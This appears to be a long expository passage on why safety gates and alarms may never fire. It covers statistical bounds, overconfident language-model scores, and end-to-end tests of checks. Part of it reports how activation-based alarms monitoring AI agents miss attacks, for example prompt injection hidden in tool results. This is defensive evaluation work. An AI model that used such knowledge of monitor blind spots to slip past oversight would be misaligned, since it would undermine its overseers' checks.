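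The rule comes from asking how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the exact figures as 29 clean trials to bound a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

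The message company's gate never fired in 5,000 messages, so 3/5,000, or 0.06%, is an upper bound on how often it fires. To bound how often hazards occur, the analyst must divide that figure by the share of hazards the gate detects. If the gate detects 90% of hazards, the bound is 0.067%, or one message in 1,500. If it detects 1%, the bound is 6%. If the gate is dead and detects nothing, there is no bound, and all 5,000 messages could have been bomb plots. The bound on firing also falls the longer a dead gate runs, so a report that presented it as a hazard rate would make hazards seem rarer every month.

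*SignalCount* (2026) states this condition for a different task, estimating how many records in a large collection match a description. The service scores a random sample, and if no record reaches the threshold, it reports an upper limit on the number of matches. That limit is valid only if every matching record scores at or above the threshold.

Kaur writes that tests of AI models are missing a measurement made on a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Testers can run their procedure on this model to measure how often it finds the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this rate, and a clean result cannot be weighed without it. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the sample. Zero harms in 520 test prompts give a bound of 0.57% for prompts of that kind, but no bound for what real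 users send unless something links the two. Some published results do not support even this limited bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a 0% reported without the number of trials may not mean that the count was exactly zero.

### Two thresholds, one trigger

Many gates fire only when two conditions are met at once, like the message company's thresholds for severity and confidence. Suppose that in another company's log, severity is high in 10% of cases and confidence is high in 60%. If the two were independent, both would be high in 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%, of cases. The gate would fire about 300 times in 5,000 cases, so nobody would expect it never to fire.

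Without independence, the separate rates give only a range for the probability that both conditions hold. If one condition holds with probability *a* and the other with probability *b*, the *Fréchet bounds* state that the probability of both is at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. Here it can be anything from 0% to 10%.

A gate that requires both high severity and high confidence may fire on every severe case or on none. For example, suppose 10 of 100 cases have high severity, 60 have high confidence and 40 have low confidence. The gate fires on all 10 severe cases if they are among the 60, and never fires if they are all among the 40. Testing each threshold separately gives the same result in both situations, so it can't show whether any case meets both.

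The separate rates guarantee that high severity and high confidence sometimes occur together only if they add up to more than 100%. If severity is high in 10% of cases, confidence would have to be high in more than 90%. Overlap is harder to guarantee with more conditions. Suppose a gate requires five conditions, each of which holds in 80% of cases. If the conditions were independent, all five would hold together in about 33% of cases. But if the cases fall into five equal groups and a different condition fails in each group, the gate can never fire.

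The remedy is to record both scores for each case and count how often both cross their thresholds. If this never happens in 5,000 independent cases, the rule of three puts the joint rate below 0.06%, far below the 6% expected if the scores were independent. The rule is appropriate here because the analyst wants to know how often the trigger occurs. If both scores do cross in some cases, the result is less conclusive, since those cases may all be harmless, like the film quotation about a bomb.

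### Credit for layers of protection

Designers often accept an imperfect check because other checks back it up. If three independent checks each miss 10% of hazards, all three miss together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 1 in 1,000. If one of them cannot fire, it misses every hazard, and the combined miss rate rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 1, or 1 in 100. Ten times as many hazards get through, although the system diagram still shows three checks.

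Process safety, the field concerned with fires, explosions and leaks at industrial plants, has a formal method for this calculation called *layer of protection analysis*. Engineers take one accident scenario at a time, estimate how often it would start, and multiply that frequency by each layer's chance of failing when it is needed, which AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* calls the *probability of failure on demand*. Suppose a fuel tank would overflow once every ten years without protection. Three layers with a failure probability of 0.1 each reduce this to once in 10,000 years. If one layer cannot work, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years, but the analysis still gives once in 10,000.

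The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of hazards could all miss the same 10%. The Fréchet bounds apply to joint failures too. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, the bounds show that both fail together in 0% to 10% of cases, whereas multiplying gives 2%. Srivastava therefore recommends using the bounds for AI safeguards unless someone has demonstrated independence.

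Because each layer reduces the calculated risk so much, engineers have rules about which layers they may count. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, guidance written after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer needs ways to detect the approaching hazard, determine what to do, and act in time. If any of these is missing, engineers may treat the layer only as an improvement to another layer.

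A safety check that can never receive its triggering input cannot detect the hazard, even if its sensor, threshold and shut-off valve all work perfectly. Its probability of failure on demand is 1, so multiplying the risk by it changes nothing. The fuel storage guidance covers a very similar case. If an overflow begins because a tank gauge has failed, engineers are not allowed to count an alarm that uses the same gauge. A gauge stuck at half full will never send the alarm a high reading, however much fuel goes in.

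*Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that the strict rule of giving no credit to a partly dependent layer is pessimistic, because such a layer still reduces the risk somewhat. This argument does not apply to a dead gate, which provides no reduction, but it does apply to a gate that only some hazards can trigger. Suppose half of all dangerous cases reach a gate in a form it recognises, and it stops 90% of those. It then stops 45% of all hazards and misses 55%, so it deserves a little credit. A test at the gate's own input would show a failure rate of only 10%, which would give the gate far too much credit.

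Srivastava applies the idea of earned credit to AI systems. A safeguard starts as merely present, then moves up a level when reviewers examine its design, another when testers measure its effect, and a last one when an independent party verifies the measurement. A safeguard against a severe or irreversible harm must reach at least the level of measured effect before it counts. One way to measure the effect is to cause the same failures with the safeguard on and off, and compare how often harm follows. In an invented example, harm follows in 12 of 40 trials without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. Allowing for chance, this supports a claim that the safeguard cuts the risk to at most 41% of its former level. If the safeguard were a dead gate, the two rates would differ only by chance. Srivastava has not tested whether the framework improves decisions, but this comparison does not depend on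 the rest of the framework.

### Fifty-nine harmless cases

A gate can fail by firing on a safe case or by staying silent on an unsafe one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the rate of the first failure among safe cases as *false alarm risk* and the rate of the second among unsafe cases as *missed detection risk*. A gate that never fires has a false alarm risk of 0% and a missed detection risk of 100%, so it would look perfect to anyone who checked only for false alarms.

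This matters because developers often choose a threshold by limiting false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studies alarms that compute a suspicion score from the internal activity of an AI agent's language model. The developer collects scores from harmless cases and looks for a threshold that at most 5% of future harmless cases will exceed. Gao requires 95% confidence in that limit and finds that this takes at least 59 independent harmless cases.

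The reasoning resembles the rule of three. The most cautious threshold the data can support is the highest score among the harmless cases, so that the alarm sounds only above it. A threshold is too low if more than 5% of harmless cases exceed it. The chance that all *m* cases in the sample fall at or below such a threshold is less than 0.95 to the power *m*. For the developer to be 95% confident that the highest score is not too low, this figure must be 5% or less. It is 5.1% with 58 cases and 4.8% with 59, so 59 are needed. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, 29 cases are enough. The cases must be separate tasks, since 59 attempts at the same task would not be independent.

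With fewer cases, no finite threshold meets the standard, so Gao's procedure sets the threshold to infinity and the alarm cannot fire. This happened in a test of agents that use a web browser, where only 23 independent harmless cases were available. Gao records this as an abstention, not a success, but a dashboard that showed only the false-alarm rate would display zero.

Having 59 harmless cases allows a finite threshold but doesn't show how well the alarm detects dangerous cases, because the calculation includes none. In three other settings, Gao had between 69 and 372 harmless cases and could set a threshold for the 5% limit. An alarm that combined the model's internal activity with the visible text detected 64% of its targets in one setting and 72% in another. In the third, where agents read tool results containing an attacker's instructions, it detected only 1 of 38. A different version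 of the alarm in that setting ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones about 92% of the time, but it detected none of the 38 because none scored above the threshold.

The limit on false alarms also depends on future harmless cases resembling those in the sample. In the setting with the attacker's instructions, an alarm with a 10% limit sounded on 18.7% of harmless test cases. *CURA* (2026), which certifies alarm thresholds for agents that operate computers, reports that the false-alarm rate tripled when its threshold was applied to runs from a different planning model.

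To certify that a gate detects dangerous cases, a developer has to test it on some. If 29 independent dangerous cases, representative of the real hazard, enter at the start of the pipeline and the gate stops them all, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such cases. Pairs of scores entered directly at the gate would not count towards the 29.

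## Experiments on the scores that language models produce

Companies that use a language model to answer questions or sort cases often want a person to check the doubtful ones. A simple way to find them is to ask the model to give a confidence with each answer, such as 85 out of 100. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the software acts on the answer, and otherwise it sends the case to a reviewer. This check can trigger a review only if the model sometimes gives a confidence below the threshold.

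Scores are *saturated* when they cluster at one end of their scale and other values rarely appear. Several recent experiments have found saturation in the confidence that language models state.

### Ninety-five or higher

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models that anyone can download and run on a home computer. They had 3 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and one was a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Cacioli registered the predictions and analysis in advance.

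Each model answered 524 trivia questions and was told to "state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100" after each answer. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers. This share was between 87% and 97% for six of the models and 72% for the seventh. Their confidence was far too high, since five of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right.

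These results can be used to estimate how many of 1,000 similar cases the rule "escalate below 50" would send to review. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 never gave a score below 50 in more than 500 answers each, so the best estimate for them is zero, though by the rule of three the true number could be as high as about 6. The other five models gave scores of 50 or more in over 95% of their answers, so the estimate for each is fewer than 50.

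In those five models, between 1.4% and 5.1% of wrong answers had a confidence below 50. If a model got 300 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the reviewers would see only 4 to 15 of its wrong answers, and the company would act on the rest of them.

Raising the threshold makes the gate fire more often. "Escalate below 95" would send an average of 83 of 1,000 cases to review, ranging from 32 to 276 depending on the model. How much this helps depends on whether the wrong answers have lower scores than the right ones. This is commonly measured by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The seven models ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, a little better than chance.

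Rescaling the scores does not solve the problem. If a model gives every answer a score of 95 and is right 70% of the time, its owner can replace each 95 with 70, which is correct on average. But all the answers will still have the same score, so no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

Cacioli also tried a scale of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", to see whether the models would use the lower values again. For most models, hardly any answers were now rated at the top of the scale. But five of the models stopped answering the trivia questions properly, and their accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 4.2%. The software could parse only 31% of Llama 3.1's replies and 14% of those from the DeepSeek-trained model. The prompt asked for a rating of "the answer above" and forbade any explanation, so some models may have given a rating without an answer.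 A team that checked only whether the scores were still at the top of the scale could have mistaken this for an improvement.

These results come from one plain prompt for each format, one kind of question and small models whose software always chose the most likely output. Cacioli notes that other researchers found more graded confidence in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The small models still had some information about their own errors. Their stated confidence, averaged over the seven models for each question, was clearly lower for the harder questions (a correlation of 0.50).

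### Peer reviewers who are never unsure

Scientific conferences often ask reviewers to rate their confidence in their review from 1 to 5. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five language models review 1,000 papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences, and compared the 11,000 resulting reviews with the human reviews. Each model used both a longer and a shorter version of the instructions.

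| Reviewer | Confidence 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 or lower with shorter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.8% | 33.2% | 46.0% | 12.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0% | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 0.0% | 27.2% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.0% | 0.1% | 77.0% | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% | 3.5% | 61.4% | 34.9% | 0.3% |

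Żurawicki and colleagues report that the models' confidence scores were almost all 4 or 5. DeepSeek, Gemma and GPT-5 almost never gave a 5, so nearly all their scores were 4. If a conference asked for an extra reviewer whenever confidence was 2 or lower, it would do so for 88 of every 1,000 human reviews but at most 2 of every 1,000 reviews by any of these models.

Moving the threshold to 3 would make the gate depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. It would fire on 33 of 1,000 GPT-5 reviews with the longer instructions and on 272 with the shorter ones. Someone who edited the instructions to get better reviews could therefore cut escalations by about 88% without changing the gate.

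Some of the gap between humans and models may be reasonable, because conferences sometimes give people papers outside their specialism, while a model has the same broad knowledge for every paper. The comparison also doesn't test whether reviews with low confidence were worse. But it shows that when a model replaces human reviewers, its scores may never cross a threshold copied from the human system.

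### Frontier models

The most capable models make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of their high-confidence answers are correct. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better or whether some evidence supported an answer. Each model gave a probability for every allowed verdict, and the researchers used the largest as its confidence.

If there are two possible verdicts and their probabilities add up to 1, the larger probability is at least 0.5. Under this definition of confidence, a rule that escalates verdicts with a confidence below 0.5 can therefore never fire, whichever model makes the judgement.

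OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 2,883 of 3,000 judgements about evidence, or 96%, so its scores were as tightly clustered as those of the small models. It disagreed with the benchmark's label in 296 of those 2,883 cases, but many of the labels were wrong. When a person checked the disputed labels in a sample of 240 answers, only 4 of GPT-6's 32 apparent errors remained. Its scores still ranked the judgements usefully within their narrow range, with an AUROC of 0.83 on the original labels. A threshold near the top of the scale could therefore pick out many of the doubtful cases, while one in the middle would pick out almost none.

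The share of errors that such a threshold catches varies by model and task. On two sets of response pairs, Li and colleagues found that 41% and 25% of GPT-6's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 53% and 68%. A gate that escalated everything with a confidence below 0.9 would catch 59% and 75% of GPT-6's errors, but only 47% and 32% of Gemini's.

Results were worst on 200 longer answers that the judges had to check without reference text. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 56% of them, close to guessing, yet its average confidence was 0.96. Frontier models' scores therefore still saturate. On some tasks the scores still rank answers usefully, but on others they are both high and uninformative. The generative judges with reasoning ran mostly at low effort, and more reasoning might change the figures.

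### Five confident answers at once

Some systems act only when several scores are high together. Nandakishore (2026) examined this in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* with Laya Typed-Decisions, a small open model that answers multiple-choice questions about office work such as invoices and security alerts. Each case had five questions. The plan was to accept the model's confident answers and pass the others to a stronger judge.

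When the gate treated each question separately and accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.70, it accepted 67% of 1,000 answers. When it accepted a case only if all five answers reached 0.80, it accepted 11 of 200 cases. About 53% of single answers reached 0.80, so if the five were independent, all of them would reach it in 0.53⁵, or about 4%, of cases. That is 8 or 9 out of 200, close to the observed 11. Without assuming independence, the Fréchet bounds allow any share of cases from zero to just over half.

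The strict rule did not select better cases. In the 11 cases it accepted, 14.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 14.0% of answers accepted one at a time. Eleven cases are too few for a precise comparison, but Nandakishore found that the rule had no significant advantage over choosing cases at random.

In this system, a case that fails the test goes to a stronger judge, so the strict rule wastes money but does little harm. The same rule would be dangerous in a system that lets cases through by default. If a moderation service blocked a message only when all five of its stages scored it as harmful with high confidence, and their scores on harmful messages were like Laya's, it would block about one harmful message in 18.

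Scores that are too low cause the opposite problem to scores that saturate at the top. As published, Laya had an average confidence of 0.55, although 77% of its answers were right. A threshold of 0.70 accepted only 19% of them. After Nandakishore rescaled the scores to match the model's accuracy, the same threshold accepted 67%. The model gave nearly the same answers in both tests, and the difference in acceptance came from the step before the threshold, which converted the model's raw outputs into probabilities.

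*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) reports an extreme case from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Liu recorded how several trained programs behaved in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and turned the records into rules of the form "in this situation, take this action". A combined program followed these rules and used a fallback when no rule applied. At first, Liu kept a rule only if the original program had taken the same action at least 90% of the time in that situation. So few rules qualified that the combined program used the fallback for 100% of decisions in the test.

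Liu then lowered the requirement to 70%, and in the later pole-balancing test a rule applied to 98% of decisions. The combined program scored 206 in that test, while the fallback alone scored the maximum of 500, so anyone who judged the system by its score could have preferred the version whose rules never ran. Liu compared two settings rather than searching systematically, and the programs were not language models, but the result shows how a strict entry requirement can keep a whole component from running while the system still performs well.

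### Scores that separate right answers from wrong ones

The natural reply is that asking a model for a number is a poor way to measure its confidence, and that better measurements exist. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) supports this with a direct comparison. Alves and Vermeersch had a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters answer 10,705 questions, almost all of them about a passage of text that contained the answer. It got 81% right. For each kind of score, they then measured how many answers could be released without review if the released answers had to reach a given accuracy.

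| Score | Released at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained score that reads the model's internal state | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Best trained score that reads only the text (at the 95% target) | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Verdict from a separate call to the same model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

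The best score came from a simple probe that uses some of the numbers inside the model. Alves and Vermeersch multiplied each of these numbers by a weight, added the results and converted the sum into a probability. They found the weights by training on about 75,000 answers that software had marked right or wrong. They did not change the language model.

At the 95% target, this score would release 621 of 1,000 answers, about 31 of them wrong. The reviewers would get the other 379, about 160 of them wrong, so they would see roughly five sixths of all the mistakes while reading less than two fifths of the answers.

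The model's stated confidence took only 8 different values across the 10,705 answers. At a threshold of 0.5, nearly every answer passed, including most of the wrong ones. To reach even 90% accuracy, the company would have had to send every answer to review. No threshold between these extremes was useful, because too many right and wrong answers had the same score.

*Calibration*, a common quality check, would not have revealed this. It measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so even a model that gives every answer the same score can be perfectly calibrated. The stated confidence had an average gap of 0.07, among the best in the comparison, while the trained score had a gap of 0.22. Alves and Vermeersch later corrected the trained score's calibration with a simple rescaling, which left the order of the answers unchanged.

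Word probabilities take less work to use because they need no training, but their AUROC depended on which words were averaged. It was 0.80 for the answer alone and 0.64 for everything the model wrote, including an explanation and formatting. Some commercial services do not reveal these probabilities.

Results in content moderation are more mixed. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict when a moderation model was wrong. Its inputs included word probabilities, stated confidence and a flag for missing evidence or unclear policy. They chose the threshold that minimised total cost on labelled examples, counting a human review as 64% of the cost of an uncaught mistake. On about 900 text decisions by GPT-4o mini, the best gate based on raw probabilities escalated 331 to human review and cost $132, more than the $127 cost of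 trusting every decision. The trained gate escalated 148 and cost $38. On a harder set of videos, the trained gate reduced costs for some models but not others. With Qwen3 32B, it cost $47, compared with $42 for no gate. The models were older, and a company that considers a missed hazard far more expensive than a review would choose other thresholds.

Li and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial service that returns probabilities for a set of verdicts without writing any text. JEV was right in 55% of the cases where its confidence was below 0.6 and in 98% of the cases where its confidence was 1. They fixed a confidence threshold in advance and sent the 31% of cases below it to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of responses, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets, the combination had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 to match GPT-6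 alone.

The right threshold remains uncertain even with labelled data. Nandakishore chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted answers differed from those of another AI model. The disagreement rate was 9.2% on the answers used to choose the threshold and 14.0% on new ones, because the same 1,000 answers were used both to rescale the scores and to set the threshold. One mistaken rating of a security incident had a confidence of exactly 1, so no threshold could have caught it. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by allowing for chance when they set the threshold. With about 100 labelled cases, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

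### Thresholds set at a percentile

A company can also send the least confident 10% of cases to review instead of choosing a fixed threshold. If a model's scores all lie between 90 and 99, the threshold might settle at 92, and the gate will fire even though none of the scores is low. This keeps the threshold within the range of the scores and lets the company match the number of escalations to the number of reviewers.

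It guarantees nothing about which cases the reviewers get. Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, gives a formula that explains why. Let *q* be the share of answers that are right, *s* the share of wrong answers that the gate escalates, and *f* the share of right answers that it escalates. The overall escalation rate *e* is then

*e* = *s*(1 − *q*) + *fq*

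A percentile rule fixes *e*, the share of all cases escalated. The same *e* can result from many combinations of *s*, the share of errors escalated, and *f*, the share of correct answers escalated. If the score contains no information about errors, *s* and *f* both equal *e*, and the gate does no better than random selection. For example, if a model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the company reviews 100, a gate using such a score would catch, on average, 10% of the errors, or 20 of 200.

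| Score | *s* | *f* | Wrong answers reviewed | Right answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 40% | 2.5% | 80 of 200 | 20 of 800 |
| Uninformative | 10% | 10% | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Misleading | 2% | 12% | 4 of 200 | 96 of 800 |

A dashboard that counted escalations would show 100 in every row. To tell the rows apart, the company needs the correct answers for a sample of cases, including some that the gate let through.

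Even a percentile threshold may not fire if the scores saturate. If 970 of 1,000 cases have a confidence of 100, the 10th percentile is 100. A rule that escalates scores *below* the percentile then sends 30 cases, and one that escalates scores *at or below* it sends all 1,000. If every case scores 100, the first rule sends none and the second sends all. The software can pick 100 cases by breaking ties at random, but most of those cases are then chosen at random.

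When data change over time, each way of setting the threshold has a different problem. If the company calculates the percentile once and keeps that number, the escalation rate can drift. Alves and Vermeersch applied their trained score to six sets of questions that were not used in training. With the threshold held at 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%. A new threshold, chosen using the correct answers to the new questions, could restore 95% accuracy, but it released only 21% of answers, about a third of the earlier share. The other kinds of score released at most 0.4%.

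Laya did worse on unfamiliar material. Nandakishore asked it to check 120 claims against 24 invented documents, and its accuracy was 62%. Hardly any of its confidence scores exceeded 0.77, so a threshold of 0.80 would have sent almost every claim to review. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 let through 17.5% of the claims, and nearly a quarter of those verdicts were wrong. No threshold met the 10% target.

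If the company instead recalculates the percentile every day, the escalation rate stays at 10% however many cases are dangerous. Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous in a normal week and 30% are dangerous during an attack. Even a perfect score would let through two thirds of the dangerous cases during the attack, because reviewers would still receive only 10% of all cases. In a week with no dangerous cases, the gate would still escalate 10%. The number of alarms therefore no longer indicates the level of danger, and a steady count can falsely reassure people just as an empty log can.

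Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also review some of the answers that the gate releases with high confidence. If reviewers check 200 of these answers at random each week and usually find about 10 mistakes, finding 24 in one week suggests that the gate has begun to let more errors through, even if the scores and the escalation rate look the same.

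## Tests that force a check to fire

Reviewing a random sample of the cases a gate lets through works well when mistakes are common. If only one case in 100,000 is dangerous, 200 random checks a week will almost never include one. Testers can instead create a dangerous case and see whether the gate stops it.

Testers have to decide where the test case enters the system. If they place it directly at the gate and the gate blocks it, they know that the gate responds to such an input. In *end-to-end injection*, they insert the case at the start of the pipeline, where a real hazard would enter. If the gate then blocks it, the test has also produced a witness, because the system delivered the trigger to the gate.

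### An overdose that never reaches the gate

Suppose a hospital pharmacy processes written prescriptions in four steps.

1. A language model reads the prescription and extracts the drug and the dose.
2. A clean-up stage looks up the highest permitted dose. The model sometimes misses a decimal point, so this stage replaces any dose above the maximum with the maximum.
3. A gate blocks the order if the dose is above the maximum.
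4. If the gate lets the order through, a printer makes the label from the original prescription.

A test might simulate a doctor mistakenly prescribing 100 mg of a drug whose maximum dose is 30 mg. The result depends on where the testers enter the dose.

| Where the 100 mg dose enters | Dose that reaches the gate | Gate blocks? |
|---|---|---|
| At the gate | 100 mg | yes |
| Just before the clean-up stage | 30 mg | no |
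| On a written prescription | 30 mg | no |

The gate works, but it can never receive an overdose. The patient gets 100 mg, because the label repeats what the doctor wrote.

Starting the test from the written prescription shows that an overdose gets through, but a broken gate would give the same result. Testers can find the cause by moving the entry point one stage at a time, which shows that the clean-up stage removes the value that would trigger the gate.

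A successful end-to-end test covers only cases that take the same path. If the clean-up stage ignored liquid medicines, an overdose of cough syrup would reach the gate and the test would pass, even though every overdose of tablets would still get through undetected.

### Proof tests of industrial trips

Chemical plants use *trips*, which shut equipment down when a measurement passes a set limit. A trip can go years without being needed, so engineers run *proof tests* to find faults that normal operation doesn't reveal. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, calls for tests under the conditions expected when the trip acts. It also calls for end-to-end tests at suitable intervals, which should include the impulse lines, narrow tubes that connect the process to a sensor. If sludge blocks one of these tubes, the trip will still work when a technician feeds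 a simulated reading into the electronics, but high pressure in the vessel won't reach the sensor.

Creating the real conditions that trigger a check is often impractical. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists reasons tests miss faults. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it. Engineers cannot test some parts in the usual way while the plant is running, and testing others would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material. Some faults have no direct test, and the chosen method sometimes cannot find every fault.

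These gaps matter because engineers typically calculate a trip's reliability by assuming that the test finds every hidden dangerous fault. Suppose a trip has a 2% chance of developing such a fault each year and is tested annually. A fault then lasts about six months on average before the test finds it, so the trip is out of action about 1% of the time. But if a tenth of these faults are ones the test cannot detect, they remain until the equipment is replaced. If that happens after 20 years, the trip is out of action about 2.9% of the time over that period, nearly three times the calculated figure.

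A trigger that was unreachable from the start is worse, because repeating the same test never reveals it. HSE's guidance on control systems, for example, discusses chemical reactions in which a vessel can overheat if its stirrer stops working. It recommends measuring the torque on the stirrer instead of the speed of its shaft, because the shaft keeps turning if the blades fall off. If an engineer tested a speed alarm by stopping the shaft, the alarm would sound. That test would cover everything from the shaft to the siren, but the alarm would still miss the loss of the blades. An end-to-end test must therefore start from the hazard itself, or from something that affects the instruments in the same way.

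Proof tests can also introduce faults. A technician might close a valve to isolate a sensor and forget to reopen it, leaving a working sensor cut off from the process. HSE says the test procedure should state how to return the sensor to service and how to verify that this was done.

### A harmless file that antivirus programs treat as a virus

Testing antivirus software with a real virus would be dangerous. EICAR, a European organisation for antivirus research, compares it in *Download Anti Malware Testfile* to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. EICAR instead offers a harmless 68-character program that most antivirus products treat as a virus. According to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), by the anti-malware testing standards organisation AMTSO, researchers created the program in the early 1990s so that helpdesk staff could read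 it to a customer over the telephone.

The EICAR test file tests different things depending on how it arrives. If the customer types it into a text editor and saves it, the test shows whether the scanner checks files on that computer. EICAR also provides the file in a compressed archive, and in an archive nested inside another, to test how deeply the scanner looks. AMTSO runs a web page that starts downloading the file as soon as a browser opens the page. This is close to end-to-end injection, because the file takes the same route as malware from a hostile website.

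Even by that route, detecting the file is little evidence that the scanner would recognise real malware. The current definition requires a test file to begin with the exact 68 characters, have only blank characters after them and be no longer than 128 characters. A scanner can follow this rule without using any of the methods it needs for new malware, such as analysing what a program does. AMTSO says a detection shows only that the scanner is installed and active. It does not prove that the scanner is configured properly or can detect any real virus. A scanner that misses the file may still work, because antivirus products don't have to recognise it.

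The pharmacy ran its test at the gate, which confirmed that the gate could recognise an overdose without checking whether one could get there. Downloading an EICAR file tests whether a file can reach the scanner, but it doesn't show that the scanner can recognise a real virus. A system can pass both kinds of test and still miss a dangerous input if something along the route changes it, as the pharmacy's clean-up stage did.

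A special rule for test cases can also create a weakness. AMTSO describes a computer worm that began with the EICAR characters, which many products identified as the harmless test file when it first appeared. EICAR and the antivirus companies later agreed on the stricter definition, which limits what can follow the 68 characters.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

At airports, the safety check is often a person who looks at X-ray images of bags. Screeners hardly ever see a bomb, and people miss more threats when threats are rare. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports the threat and gives the screener feedback. In Britain, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*, operators use a set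 of fictional images approved for the country's screening equipment.

Software adds the projected threat to the image after the machine has scanned the bag, so it tests the screener but not the scanner. If a fault made real explosives too faint to see, a stored image of a bomb could still look clear. To test the whole system, someone would have to send a bag containing an imitation bomb through the machine.

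The fictional threats also need to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle to the rest of the luggage. In others, a weapon was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags.

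Screeners at that airport detected an average of 88% of projected threats. If they caught every image that looked unrealistic, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. The study argues that the method still serves its purpose because two thirds of the images looked realistic. The extra threats and the feedback may also make screeners better at finding real threats. Most tests lack this benefit; testing an industrial trip, for example, does not make it more sensitive.

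### Showing that each condition matters

When a gate has several conditions, testers also have to decide which combinations to try. For software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, an aviation standard requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), where tests must show that each condition can change the decision while the others stay the same.

The message company's gate blocks a message if severity is at least 8 and confidence is at least 0.9. Three tests are enough for MC/DC.

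| Severity and confidence | Severity high? | Confidence high? | Gate blocks? | If the system can never produce this combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0.95 | yes | yes | yes | the gate never fires |
| 9 and 0.70 | yes | no | no | the confidence condition makes no difference |
| 5 and 0.95 | no | yes | no | the severity condition makes no difference |

The inputs (9, 0.95) and (9, 0.70) differ only in confidence but lead to different decisions, so confidence affects the decision. Comparing (9, 0.95) with (5, 0.95) shows the same for severity. A test in which both are low is unnecessary, because raising only one of them would not change the decision. A gate with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, and a gate that requires ten conditions can meet the standard with 11 tests instead of all 1,024 combinations.

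All three tests pass if the engineers enter the pairs directly at the gate. But both comparisons need a pair that the gate blocks, and real messages never produce one. Neither condition therefore matters in the deployed system, and tests that start with real messages cannot show that either condition matters.

Other missing combinations are less serious. Suppose every severe message also had high confidence, so that the system could never produce (9, 0.70). The confidence condition would then be redundant, since deleting it would not change any decision, but the gate would still block severe messages.

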